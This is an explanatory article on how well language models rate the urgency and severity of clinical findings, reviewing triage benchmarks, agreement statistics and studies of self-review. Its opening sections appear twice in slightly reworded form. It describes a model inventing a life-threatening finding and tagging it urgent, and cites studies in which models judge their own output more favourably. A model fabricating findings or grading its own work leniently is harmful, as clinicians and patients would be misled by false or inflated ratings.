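# Can language models rate the urgency, severity and absence of their own clinical findings?

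## What does it mean for a model to rate its own clinical output?

Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now read medical records, draft clinical notes and answer patients' questions. Developers often have the model rate the findings it writes on how urgent they are, how much harm they could do, how precisely the text states them, or whether the text says they are absent. Other software then acts on the rating. A self-rating is a rating that a model gives to its own text, in the same call or a later one. Self-ratings are appealing because a model can rate every line it writes, which no hospital has enough clinicians to do, but that doesn't mean the ratings carry any information about quality.

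In a constructed example, a radiologist's report on a chest X-ray mentions a small left pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and no consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid, often a sign of pneumonia). A developer prompts a model to list the findings and tag each one, and the model lists three.

| What the model writes | Status | Specificity | Urgency | Severity | In the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
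| Small left pleural effusion | present | high | medium | low | yes |
| No consolidation | absent | low | low | low | yes |
| Right tension pneumothorax | present | high | high | high | no |

The model fills in every column except the last. A tension pneumothorax is air trapped under pressure in the chest, and it can kill quickly. The model made up this finding, which nothing in the report supports.

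### What the tags are for

Real systems keep records much like this table. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model splits a radiology report into single findings, marks each as normal or abnormal, and rates it critical, urgent, notable or routine. These four tiers follow a framework from the American College of Radiology that ranks findings by how quickly someone must act on them. RadMatch scores reports that other models wrote, so its tags come from a judge (a model asked to grade an output, whoever wrote it). It compares the machine's report with a radiologist's, and its main score counts only errors in the top three tiers, so errors in routine findings don't affect it.

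A model's rating of its own output can determine whether a clinician is interrupted. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, runs a tool called AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports a study of the tool across 39,849 visits. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes as they are written and returns a colour, a rationale for the colour and a suggested action. Green appears as a checkmark, yellow as a bell that the clinician may ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

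In a later randomised trial of the same tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had an expert panel review 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. The panel rated 49.4% of them definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% mostly so. These ratings are reassuring about the advice but much less informative about the alert colour, because the sample held only red alerts and so cannot show whether red outputs were better founded than yellow ones. The trial found no significant effect on treatment failure within 14 days (2.2% of patients with the tool, 2.0% without).

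Tags also work as filters. In *RadAnnotate* (2026), models label the anatomy and observations in radiology reports. The system accepts labels above a confidence threshold and sends the other reports to a person. This worked for some kinds of label, but labels for findings that the radiologist had hedged did not match the reference acceptably well at any threshold.

The last and least visible use of a model's ratings is as training labels for other models. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort patients' messages into four levels, from self-care to emergency referral, and give its confidence and reasoning in the same output. They trained smaller classifiers on 700 of these labels without reviewing them. Two researchers then checked a separate set of 300 and kept 62% of the model's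 labels. If the 700 training labels were of similar quality, a human reviewer would have changed more than a third of them.

### Who rates whose output

AI Consult and the labeller from Zhou and Li both generate their ratings in the same model call that produces the text. A language model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it, so whatever led the model to write "right tension pneumothorax" is still in its context when it writes "urgency: high".

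The obvious remedy is to ask the same model again in a fresh call that shows only the finished text. There is some evidence that the earlier conversation matters. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked several models two-option questions about the latitude of cities, gave them advice supposedly from another model, and asked for a final answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt displayed its first answer and 32.5% when the prompt hid it. The effect disappeared when the prompt credited the displayed answer to a different model. City latitudes are very different from radiology, but the finding suggests that a model asked to grade its own text within the same conversation is biased in that text's favor.

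The benefit of reviewing in a fresh session is less clear. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 texts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had the model that had written the texts look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, so reviewing again in that session lowered the score, while the difference between a single review and a fresh-session review was not significant.

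The remaining option is to use a different model as the reviewer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up on the same texts, found no significant difference between the strongest outside reviewer, GPT-5.4, and the original model in a fresh session. The two caught partly different errors, and one review from each together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. Like Song, I would not put much weight on the models being different, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. The gain may come from using a more capable reviewer. None of these texts was clinical, and finding errors is not the same task as grading urgency.

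## What does it mean for a model to rate its own clinical output?

Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now read medical records, draft clinical notes and answer patients' questions. The people who build these tools often have the model attach ratings to what it writes: how urgent a finding is, how much harm it could do, how precisely the text states it, or whether the text says the finding is absent. Other software then acts on the rating. A self-rating is a rating that a model gives to its own text, in the same call or a later one. Self-ratings are appealing because a model can rate every line it writes and no hospital has enough clinicians to do that, but this doesn't mean the ratings carry any information about quality.

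In a constructed example, a radiologist's report on a chest X-ray notes a small left pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and no consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid, often a sign of pneumonia). A developer prompts a model to list the findings and tag each one, and the model writes three tags.

| What the model writes | Status | Specificity | Urgency | Severity | In the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
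| Small left pleural effusion | present | high | medium | low | yes |
| No consolidation | absent | low | low | low | yes |
| Right tension pneumothorax | present | high | high | high | no |

The model fills in every column except the last. A tension pneumothorax is air trapped under pressure in the chest, and it can kill quickly. The model made up this finding, which nothing in the report supports.

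### What the tags are for

Real systems keep records much like this table. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model splits a radiology report into single findings and marks each as normal or abnormal. The model also assigns each finding to one of four tiers (critical, urgent, notable or routine), following an American College of Radiology framework that ranks findings by how quickly someone must act on them. RadMatch scores reports that other models wrote, so its tags come from a judge, which is a model that grades an output whether or not it wrote that output. It compares the machine's report with a radiologist's, and its main score counts only errors in the top three tiers, so errors in routine findings don't affect that score.

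In a clinic, a model's rating of its own output can determine whether the software interrupts the clinician. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads notes as the clinician writes them and returns a colour, a rationale for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a checkmark, yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool across 39,849 visits.

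In a later randomised trial of the same tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had an expert panel review 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. The panel rated 49.4% of them definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% mostly so. These ratings are reassuring about the advice but much less informative about the alert colour, because a sample of only red alerts can't show whether red outputs were better founded than yellow ones. The trial found no significant effect on treatment failure within 14 days (2.2% of patients with the tool, 2.0% without).

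Tags can also serve as filters. In *RadAnnotate* (2026), models label the anatomy and observations in radiology reports. The system accepts labels above a confidence threshold and sends the harder reports to a person. This worked for some kinds of label but not for uncertain findings, where the labels didn't match the reference acceptably at any threshold.

The last use of a model's ratings, as training labels for other models, is the least visible. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort patients' messages into four levels, from self-care to emergency referral, and give its confidence and reasoning in the same output. They trained smaller classifiers on 700 of these labels without correcting them. Two researchers then checked a separate set of 300 and kept 62% of the model's labels.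 If the 700 were about as good, a human reviewer would have changed more than a third of the training labels.

### Who rates whose output

AI Consult and Zhou and Li's labeller both rate their output in the same model call that produces it. A language model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. So whatever led the model to write "right tension pneumothorax" is still in its context when it writes "urgency: high".

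The obvious remedy is to ask the same model again in a fresh call that includes the finished text but not the conversation that produced it. There is some evidence that the conversation matters. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked several models two-option questions about the latitude of cities, gave them advice supposedly from another model, and then asked for a final answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt displayed its first answer and 32.5% when the prompt hid it. The effect disappeared when the prompt credited the displayed answer to a different model. Judging city latitudes is very different from radiology, but the result suggests that a model will be less likely to find fault with a text it can see is its own.

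It is less clear how much a fresh call helps. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 model-written texts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had the same model look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the fresh-session score.

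A different model can also do the rating. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up on the same texts, found no significant difference between the strongest outside reviewer, GPT-5.4, and the original model in a fresh session. The two models caught partly different errors. One review from each matched 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. However, the gain may reflect a more capable reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. None of these texts was clinical, and the reviewers were finding errors rather than grading urgency.

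A model that grades another model's output can still be related to it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Pediatric Speech-Language Pathology vignettes*, Liu (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 35 teaching cases about schoolchildren with speech and language disorders. Five models had written the cases, including an older Claude. The average grades ranged from 4.18 to 4.50 out of 5, but no clinician checked them, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. Judges can also favour their own model's work, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found for medical conversations.

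### Urgent if true

The invented pneumothorax has the highest tags in the table. Those tags are correct for a tension pneumothorax, which Corbière and colleagues give as their example of an immediately life-threatening finding, but this patient doesn't have one.

A single urgency tag combines the question of how soon a patient with this finding would need care with the question of whether this patient has it. Medical knowledge and the wording of the claim are enough to answer the first, which is about the urgency of the claim. Answering the second requires the record or the patient. How soon this patient needs care depends on both answers. A filter that keeps high-urgency findings will keep the invented finding and may well drop the effusion, which is real.

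RadMatch sensibly never treats the tier as a sign of correctness. In its example, a machine-written report includes a right middle lobe pneumonia that the radiologist's report does not support. The pneumonia is tagged "urgent", which would move it up an alert queue, but here the tag makes it a significant error and so increases the penalty.

The reverse case, in the same illustration, is worse: the radiologist reports moderate pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) and the machine's report rules it out. Taken alone, "no pulmonary edema" is a routine statement. RadMatch rates the error as urgent because it uses the higher of the two findings' tiers, but this requires the radiologist's report for comparison. A model tagging its own output has no second report, so it would give its false reassurance a low tag.

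Stated absences are also hard to rate, because their importance depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. If the doctor suspects a clot in the lungs, "no pulmonary embolism" answers the doctor's question, and RadMatch rates it critical even though it is good news. A model can't rate that sentence properly without the reason for the scan.

AI Consult's colours combine the probability and severity of harm by design. Korom and colleagues say red covers cases with "high probability or severity of harm", so a clinician can't tell from the colour alone whether a problem is near-certain but modest or unlikely but serious. There is a decent argument for this, since a busy clinician needs one signal and the rationale underneath can fill in the rest. But because the colour combines two judgements, nobody can check it against a single fact about the patient.

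### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Checking a rating means testing its reliability and validity. *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* gives the usual definitions for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Reliability is consistency, as when several nurses give one patient the same level or one nurse gives the same case the same level twice. Validity also requires that the level predict the patient's true urgency.

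A model that tags every finding urgent is perfectly reliable, in that its ratings never vary, but its tags are useless because they don't show which findings are more urgent than others. Less extreme versions of this problem occur in practice. Zhou and Li found that when two models agreed on a label, it was dependable for "self-care" but not for "urgent clinician review". A tag's validity also depends on what it is meant to measure, so a tag can be an excellent measure of a claim's urgency even if it is worthless for judging whether the claim is right.

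Raw agreement is a poor measure of either property when most findings are not urgent. Suppose a clinician marks 10 of 100 findings urgent and a model marks none. They agree on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The clinician labels 90% of findings "not urgent" and the model labels 100% of them "not urgent", so p_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. If a second model labels 10 of the 100 findings urgent, and 5 of those are among the 10 the clinician labeled urgent, it also agrees with the clinician on 90 findings. But chance agreement falls to 0.82, so kappa is 0.44.

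| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Findings marked urgent | 0 | 10 |
| Of these, urgent to the clinician | 0 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.45 |

Most urgency scales have more than two levels, and confusing "critical" with "routine" is worse than confusing "critical" with "urgent". Weighted kappa accounts for this by penalizing larger disagreements more. Linear weights penalize a three-level miss three times as much as a one-level miss, and quadratic weights penalize it nine times as much. Whether and how kappa is weighted can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. In *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, 59 medical students and 43 house officers triaged 25 written cases. Unweighted kappa was 0.28 and 0.29 ("fair"), but with either kind of weighting it rose to "moderate". A weighted kappa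 from one study is therefore not comparable with an unweighted kappa from another.

The standard weights are also symmetrical, so they penalize rating a heart attack one level too low as much as rating a cold one level too high, though only the first error is likely to hurt anybody. Any report that gives a kappa for urgency should also give the rates of over-triage (rating a case too urgent) and under-triage (not urgent enough).

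Krippendorff's alpha is the third common statistic. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and unlike Cohen's kappa it copes with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It pools all the raters' labels to work out what chance would produce, which is why the first model in the table lands slightly below 0. *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* reports an alpha of 0.78 for 69 Swiss nurses on 30 written cases. (The study glosses an alpha of 0 as total disagreement. It actually means chance level.)

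### The clinicians disagree too

Each of these statistics compares a model with a reference standard, usually a panel of clinicians, so the comparison is only as reliable as the panel. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of the problem. A senior cardiologist wrote 30 fictional outpatient notes, and three other cardiologists sorted the patients into three risk categories under European guidelines. They initially disagreed on 3 of the 30 and settled those by discussion. Eleven models and eight physicians then did the same task, with each physician working alone.

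Individual physicians' quadratic-weighted kappa against the panel ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and their pooled kappa was 0.52 (95% CI 0.28 to 0.67). The best model, GPT-4o, reached 0.69 (95% CI 0.44 to 0.84). These figures are imprecise because the study had only 30 cases, but the physicians varied so widely that if the study had used just one as the reference standard, the choice of physician could have determined how good the models looked.

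This was a favourable setting, because 20 of the 30 notes had a right answer that anyone could compute. For those notes, the guidelines prescribe a formula, SCORE2, that turns age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol into a ten-year risk, and they set thresholds for each category. When the researchers applied the formula to the risk factors the models had extracted, agreement with the panel on those notes rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model. The models had extracted the risk factors well but then got the calculation or the category wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the category that matched its own numerical estimate in only 37.5% of cases, even though it produced both in the same call.

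Urgency has no such formula, and specialists can disagree widely about it. In *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)*, two ophthalmologists grading the urgency of the same patients agreed with a kappa of only 0.22. One of them agreed better with the online tool (0.38) than with the other ophthalmologist. Radiologists can similarly disagree about how many errors in a report matter. In the body CT benchmark that Corbière and colleagues built, two radiologists' error counts for the same reports correlated at 0.69 for all errors, but at 0.40 for clinically significant ones.

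The Swiss nurses did far better than the ophthalmologists, probably in part because they were all applying an established scale. There may be no such scale for text that patients write themselves. Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, set out to build an urgency classifier for messages in Kinyarwanda and looked for an instrument to check it against. The project had named a World Health Organization manual as its basis, but that manual depends on an examination in which the assessor feels the child's hand for warmth and presses the nail bed to time the return of blood. Telephone triage protocols exist, but they are used in conversations where a nurse can ask follow-up questions. Bayizere found no instrument, in any language, validated for assigning urgency from a patient's own written words alone.

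The claim comes from one independent researcher who had no clinical collaborator and did no systematic search, so it needs support from elsewhere. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), a team that includes clinicians, write in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* that they know of no accepted standard for classifying medical urgency outside emergency medicine. Researchers have been making their own scales. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* uses three levels, Zhou and Li use four, Gatto and colleagues use six, and *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* uses eight. A model that matches clinicians on one of these scales has matched those clinicians' reading of that scale, and there is no obvious way to carry the result over to another.

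Gatto and colleagues try to avoid the problem by having their models choose which of two messages a doctor should answer first, instead of assigning levels. That judgement is easier, and it is close to what a clinician with a full inbox needs. However, the labels in two of their three datasets still depend on levels. A language model rated each clinician's reply to a patient on the six-level scale, and those ratings determined which message in a pair counted as more urgent.

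## How closely do models' urgency ratings match those of clinicians?

In most tests of urgency ratings, a model is given a description of a patient and rates how soon that patient needs care, and researchers compare its rating with a clinician's. The model usually didn't write the description, and it isn't asked to check whether the description is accurate. These tests therefore measure how well a model judges the urgency of a claim, not whether it can judge if the claim is true. But there would be little point in testing whether models can recognize true claims if they rated urgency badly.

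The broadest recent test is *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which puts 914 cases from five public datasets on one scale. Level A means monitor at home, B means see a doctor within weeks, C means see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D means go to the emergency department now. The scale and 78 of the cases come from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health. Some cases are chatbot conversations or posts from Reddit's r/AskDocs forum, and others are fictional vignettes and portal messages written by experts. *AcuityBench* kept the original urgency labels for 247 cases. Twenty emergency physicians rated the other 667, with five independently rating each case. Physicians could give two neighbouring levels, such as B|C, if they found both equally defensible.

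Five physicians often disagree, so the researchers needed a rule for deciding which cases have a right answer. They numbered the levels 1 to 4 and defined the distance between two physicians' ratings a and b as

d(a, b) = min (c_a − c_b)²

where c_a and c_b run over the levels that each physician endorsed. B and C are 1 apart, B and D are 4 apart, and B|C is at distance 0 from both B and C. If the average distance over all pairs of physicians came to more than 0.75, the case counted as ambiguous. That removed 217 cases. Another 170 had a two-level label as their agreed answer, which left 527 clear cases with a single right level.

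Under this rule, a case can count as "clear" even when the physicians disagree. If two physicians say B and three say C, six of the ten pairs differ by 1, so the average difference is 0.6 and the case counts as a clear C. A model that answers B gets no credit, though two of the five physicians gave the same answer. A good clinician would probably make some of the errors below too.

### Clear cases

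Each of 12 models labelled every case five times. Its most frequent label counted as its answer, and ties went to the more urgent level.

| Model | Exact match | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 8.4% | 14.8% |
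| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.1% | 18.2% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 72.9% | 16.5% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 25.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0% | 28.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 13.9% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.2% | 26.8% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 31.3% | 15.4% |

Most errors were one level out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini have nearly the same accuracy and would behave very differently in a clinic, because Gemini rarely under-triages and often over-triages, while GPT-5-mini does roughly the reverse. A hospital that looked only at accuracy couldn't tell them apart. (These figures are for explicit labels. When the same models answered in their own words, they tended to convey less urgency.)

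Because level A is the least urgent and level D is an emergency, all errors on level A are over-triage and all errors on level D are under-triage. Error rates on level A ranged from 13% for GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1 to 84.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. On level D, they ranged from under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which under-triaged 2 of 262 emergencies, to 34.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The models were generally less accurate on less urgent cases, so their overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of cases. Emergencies make up 262 of the 527 clear cases, so a program that answered "emergency department" every time would score 49.7%, not far below Llama's 53.3%. When Linzmayer and colleagues gave the four levels equal weight, every model's accuracy fell. The overall accuracy of 89.11% in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* should also be discounted, because 25 of its 50 vignettes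 called for immediate emergency care.

Two models in the table, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, made almost no errors on level C because they overused it, giving C to most of the cases that belonged at A or B. Accuracy on a level counts only the cases that belong there, so a model that rated every case C would score 100% on C. The paper's appendix says the two models also rated most emergencies C, but its under-triage rates rule this out, because neither model can have under-triaged more than about 90 of the 262 emergencies. The same pattern appears in the two-level cases. Llama chose an acceptable level for every C|D case, where C is right, but for only 12.9% of the A|B cases, where C is wrong.

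*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on simulated patients who revealed their symptoms over several messages. Some patients exaggerated their symptoms and others played them down. The models tended to move cases from the middle levels to the extremes, so these model families don't always favour the middle of a scale. Taking an active part in the conversation also made their urgency judgements worse. The direction of the error seems to depend on the set-up as well as the model, so a developer can't safely reuse a correction from someone else's benchmark.

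### Real triage records

Hospital records are messier than benchmark cases. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 39,375 records from a university hospital in Thessaloniki. Physicians had already assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The models assigned their own levels based on the patient's age, symptoms and any vital signs the physician had recorded.

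Agreement was much lower than on the benchmark. Exact matches ranged from 34.2% for Grok to 59.4% for DeepSeek, and quadratic-weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 Instant to 0.47 for DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5. (The paper's abstract also lists 0.467 for Claude Sonnet 4, but the results section lists 0.402.) All seven models over-triaged on average, by 0.15 to 0.74 of a level.

Each of these statistics can conceal poor performance. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest lean but also the lowest kappa. A small lean is compatible with very poor ratings because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. GPT-5 Instant also predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted, even though it rated patients as slightly too urgent on average. DeepSeek and Gemini tie on kappa, although Gemini matched the physicians exactly on only 43.6% of records, because quadratic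 weights penalize one-level errors only slightly. DeepSeek's figures also exclude the 9.6% of records for which it gave an unusable answer, but a hospital using the model couldn't exclude those patients.

The use of real patients may not explain the difference, because other things changed too. The scale has five levels instead of four, and it considers both urgency and how many tests and treatments a patient will need. The reference is normally one physician's decision rather than a panel's. That physician also saw the patient, while the model had only a short note, sometimes without vital signs, so some of the disagreement must come from what the note left out.

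Messages written by patients are no easier to rate. Zhou and Li report a kappa of only 0.35 between Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels and the final labels on the messages that two researchers checked. The researchers were revising the model's own labels, which should have favoured agreement.

Models have tended to over-triage since at least GPT-4. In a study of 100 consecutive emergency patients by Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*, GPT-4 gave a median ESI of 2, which is more urgent than the 3 given by nurses and a senior clinician with the same data. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three tools agreed with the reference on 70% to 80% of a small set of cases. They recognised every case in the highest-risk category, and their errors were mostly over-triage. However, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1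 and Qwen 2.5 7B all under-triaged more often than they over-triaged on the clear benchmark cases.

### Choosing between two patients

Judging which of two patients is worse off doesn't require a model to know where the boundaries between urgency levels lie, as assigning a level does. In the best-known study of such comparisons, *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 pairs of adult visits from a San Francisco emergency department, each pair with two different ESI levels. Given the history from each physician's note, GPT-4 correctly identified the more acute patient 89% of the time. On a subset of 500 pairs, it scored 88%, and a resident physician, who was also the paper's first author, scored 86%.

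That 89% depends on how the researchers chose the pairs. They took 1,000 pairs from each of the ten combinations of levels, so easy pairs such as "immediate" against "non-urgent" were as common as hard ones. Accuracy was 83% when weighted to match the department's actual mix of patients.

The 83% is the fairer figure to compare with the result of a much larger follow-up on children. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) randomly paired visits from two Californian children's hospitals, requiring only that their acuity levels differ. GPT-5-mini chose correctly in 73% of 114,052 pairs.

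| Levels in the pair | GPT-4, adults | GPT-5-mini, children |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate and emergent | 86% | 61% |
| Emergent and urgent | 75% | 78% |
| Urgent and less urgent | 85% | 65% |
| Less urgent and non-urgent | 68% | 70% |
| Immediate and non-urgent | 100% | 96% |

In both studies the model nearly always got the extremes right but struggled to distinguish at least some neighbouring levels. Half of the children's pairs compared "urgent" with "less urgent", which lowered the overall score. GPT-5-mini is newer than GPT-4 and had vital signs that GPT-4 lacked, so the gap suggests that children are harder to rate, though one model and one prompt can't establish that.

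Age also had a large effect on accuracy. When comparing an infant with an adolescent, GPT-5-mini identified the more urgent patient 89% of the time if it was the infant, but 52% of the time, about chance, if it was the adolescent. The reference standard was clinicians' ratings, and clinicians also tend to over-triage younger children, so the model's true bias may be larger than it appears.

Because ESI levels are judgements, Narang and colleagues also compared the ratings with the children's outcomes. In pairs where the hospital admitted one child and discharged the other, the clinicians' triage level identified the admitted child 91% of the time and the model did so 85% of the time. The model predicted deaths within 30 days and longer stays in intensive care at least as well as the triage level did. These outcomes are better evidence than agreement with a nurse or physician, but clinicians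 wrote the notes after triage and may have known more by then.

Gatto and colleagues had models compare pairs of patients' messages. They ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed, because models can favour whichever text comes first. Their most accurate model overall was a version of Google's MedGemma that they had trained for the task. It agreed with the reference on 88% of pairs of Reddit posts, 77% of pairs of real hospital messages, and 73% of pairs of invented messages, where clinicians had compared every pair directly. Accuracy was again higher for messages that were further apart on the scale. On the hospital messages, it was 92% for pairs at least four levels apart on the study's six-level scale and 72% for pairs less than two levels apart.

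The model sorts an inbox of 30 messages by comparing all 435 pairs and ranking each message by its number of wins. On all three datasets, the best model trained to compare messages scored higher than the best model that assigned each message an urgency level (0.77 against 0.66 on the hospital messages). The score rewards placing urgent messages near the top and penalises placing them near the bottom. Much of this advantage comes from training. Without it, Qwen3-32B ordered the hospital messages better by assigning levels (0.62) than by comparing pairs (0.42).

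Comparing messages also doesn't show which ones are urgent enough for an alert. A ranking puts some message at the top of every inbox, even when nobody is very ill. A forced choice between two equally urgent patients has no right answer, and Williams and colleagues left such pairs out.

The model-made labels for the Reddit posts are also questionable, even though the researchers kept only pairs with clear differences. Linzmayer and colleagues reused 362 of these posts and had five emergency physicians rate each one. The physicians disagreed enough on 133 of them (37%) to make them ambiguous.

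### Cases that divide physicians

Agreement among the physicians (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.545 over all 667 cases. It was 0.863 on the consensus cases they rated and 0.041, barely above chance, on the 217 ambiguous cases. The overall figure is the better guide to the panel's reliability, because the gap between the other two is partly a result of the researchers sorting cases by how much the physicians disagreed.

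With no right answer to score against, the researchers compared distributions. Let Q be the share of the physicians' votes at each level, with a B|C vote counting half for each, and let P be the share of a model's five answers at each level. The first measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

and KL(P‖M) is the sum over levels of P × ln(P/M). It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they have no level in common. It ignores the order of the levels. The second measure, the Wasserstein-1 distance, respects that order:

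W₁ = |F_P(A) − F_Q(A)| + |F_P(B) − F_Q(B)| + |F_P(C) − F_Q(C)|

where F is the share of answers at or below a level. It gives the average number of levels by which one would have to move the model's answers to reproduce the physicians'.

Suppose one physician says A, one says B, two say C and one says D, and a model answers C all five times. Then JSD is 0.27 and W₁ is 0.8. If the model had answered B every time or D every time, JSD would be 0.42 either way, but W₁ would be 1.0 for B and 1.4 for D.

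The 12 models' averages ranged from 0.245 to 0.327 for JSD and from 0.816 to 0.957 for W₁, similar to the scores of the model in the example that always answers C. Their answers were more concentrated than the physicians' judgements. This comparison is partly unfair to the models, because asking one model five times is not like asking five people, and a single physician would presumably repeat herself too. Pooling the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a better comparison. The pooled answers were closer to the physicians' judgements (0.191 and 0.738), but more than half of them fell on a single level in 91.2% of the cases, while the physicians' judgements were similarly concentrated in only 8.3%. The pooled ratings were also about a third of a level more urgent than the physicians'.

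The researchers then replaced one physician's answer at a time on each panel with a model's. This changed the panel's median rating in 31.7% to 38.6% of substitutions, depending on the model. When physicians agree hardly better than chance, replacing one of them with another physician would also change the median often. This rate also doesn't distinguish good models from bad ones. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B changed the median equally often, although GPT-4.1 raised the panel's alpha by 0.093 and Llama by 0.001.

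The physicians seem to disagree more about the threshold for action than about how to read the case. GPT-5.4 received the physicians' votes, identified the deciding question in each case and chose an urgency level. An outside emergency physician reviewed 20 of the most contested cases and rated the model's account of that question at least 4 out of 5 every time. But the physician chose the same level as the model in only 10 cases, and the same level as the panel's median in only 6. In one case, a patient had unequal pupils after a blow to the head. For both the physician and the model, the deciding question was whether the difference was new, but the physician chose the emergency department and the model chose monitoring at home.

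### Suicide risk

Clinicians also disagree about suicide risk. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, had GPT-4o Mini write fictional journal entries and selected 125 that clinicians found believable. Five behavioural health experts and five GPT models then rated the risk in each entry as none, low, moderate or high. The models' combined rating matched the experts' consensus exactly on 65.6% of entries, compared with about 30% expected by chance. The experts' exact agreement with one another was 56%. A consensus is easier to match than another individual because it evens out individual quirks, so the higher figure doesn't make the models better raters than the experts.

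Agreement rose to 92%, with a kappa of 0.84, when the researchers merged the four levels into "intervene" (moderate or high) and "do not intervene" (none or low). The counts suggest that much of the original disagreement was between no risk and low risk, which lead to the same decision. The experts put 55 entries at no risk and 20 at low risk, while the models put 31 and 40 there. Ratings that are unreliable on four levels can still support a yes-or-no filter if the cut-off does not fall between levels that raters often confuse. Such a filter helps less where the experts themselves are unsure, since agreement about intervening was 83% on the entries they rated with the least confidence.

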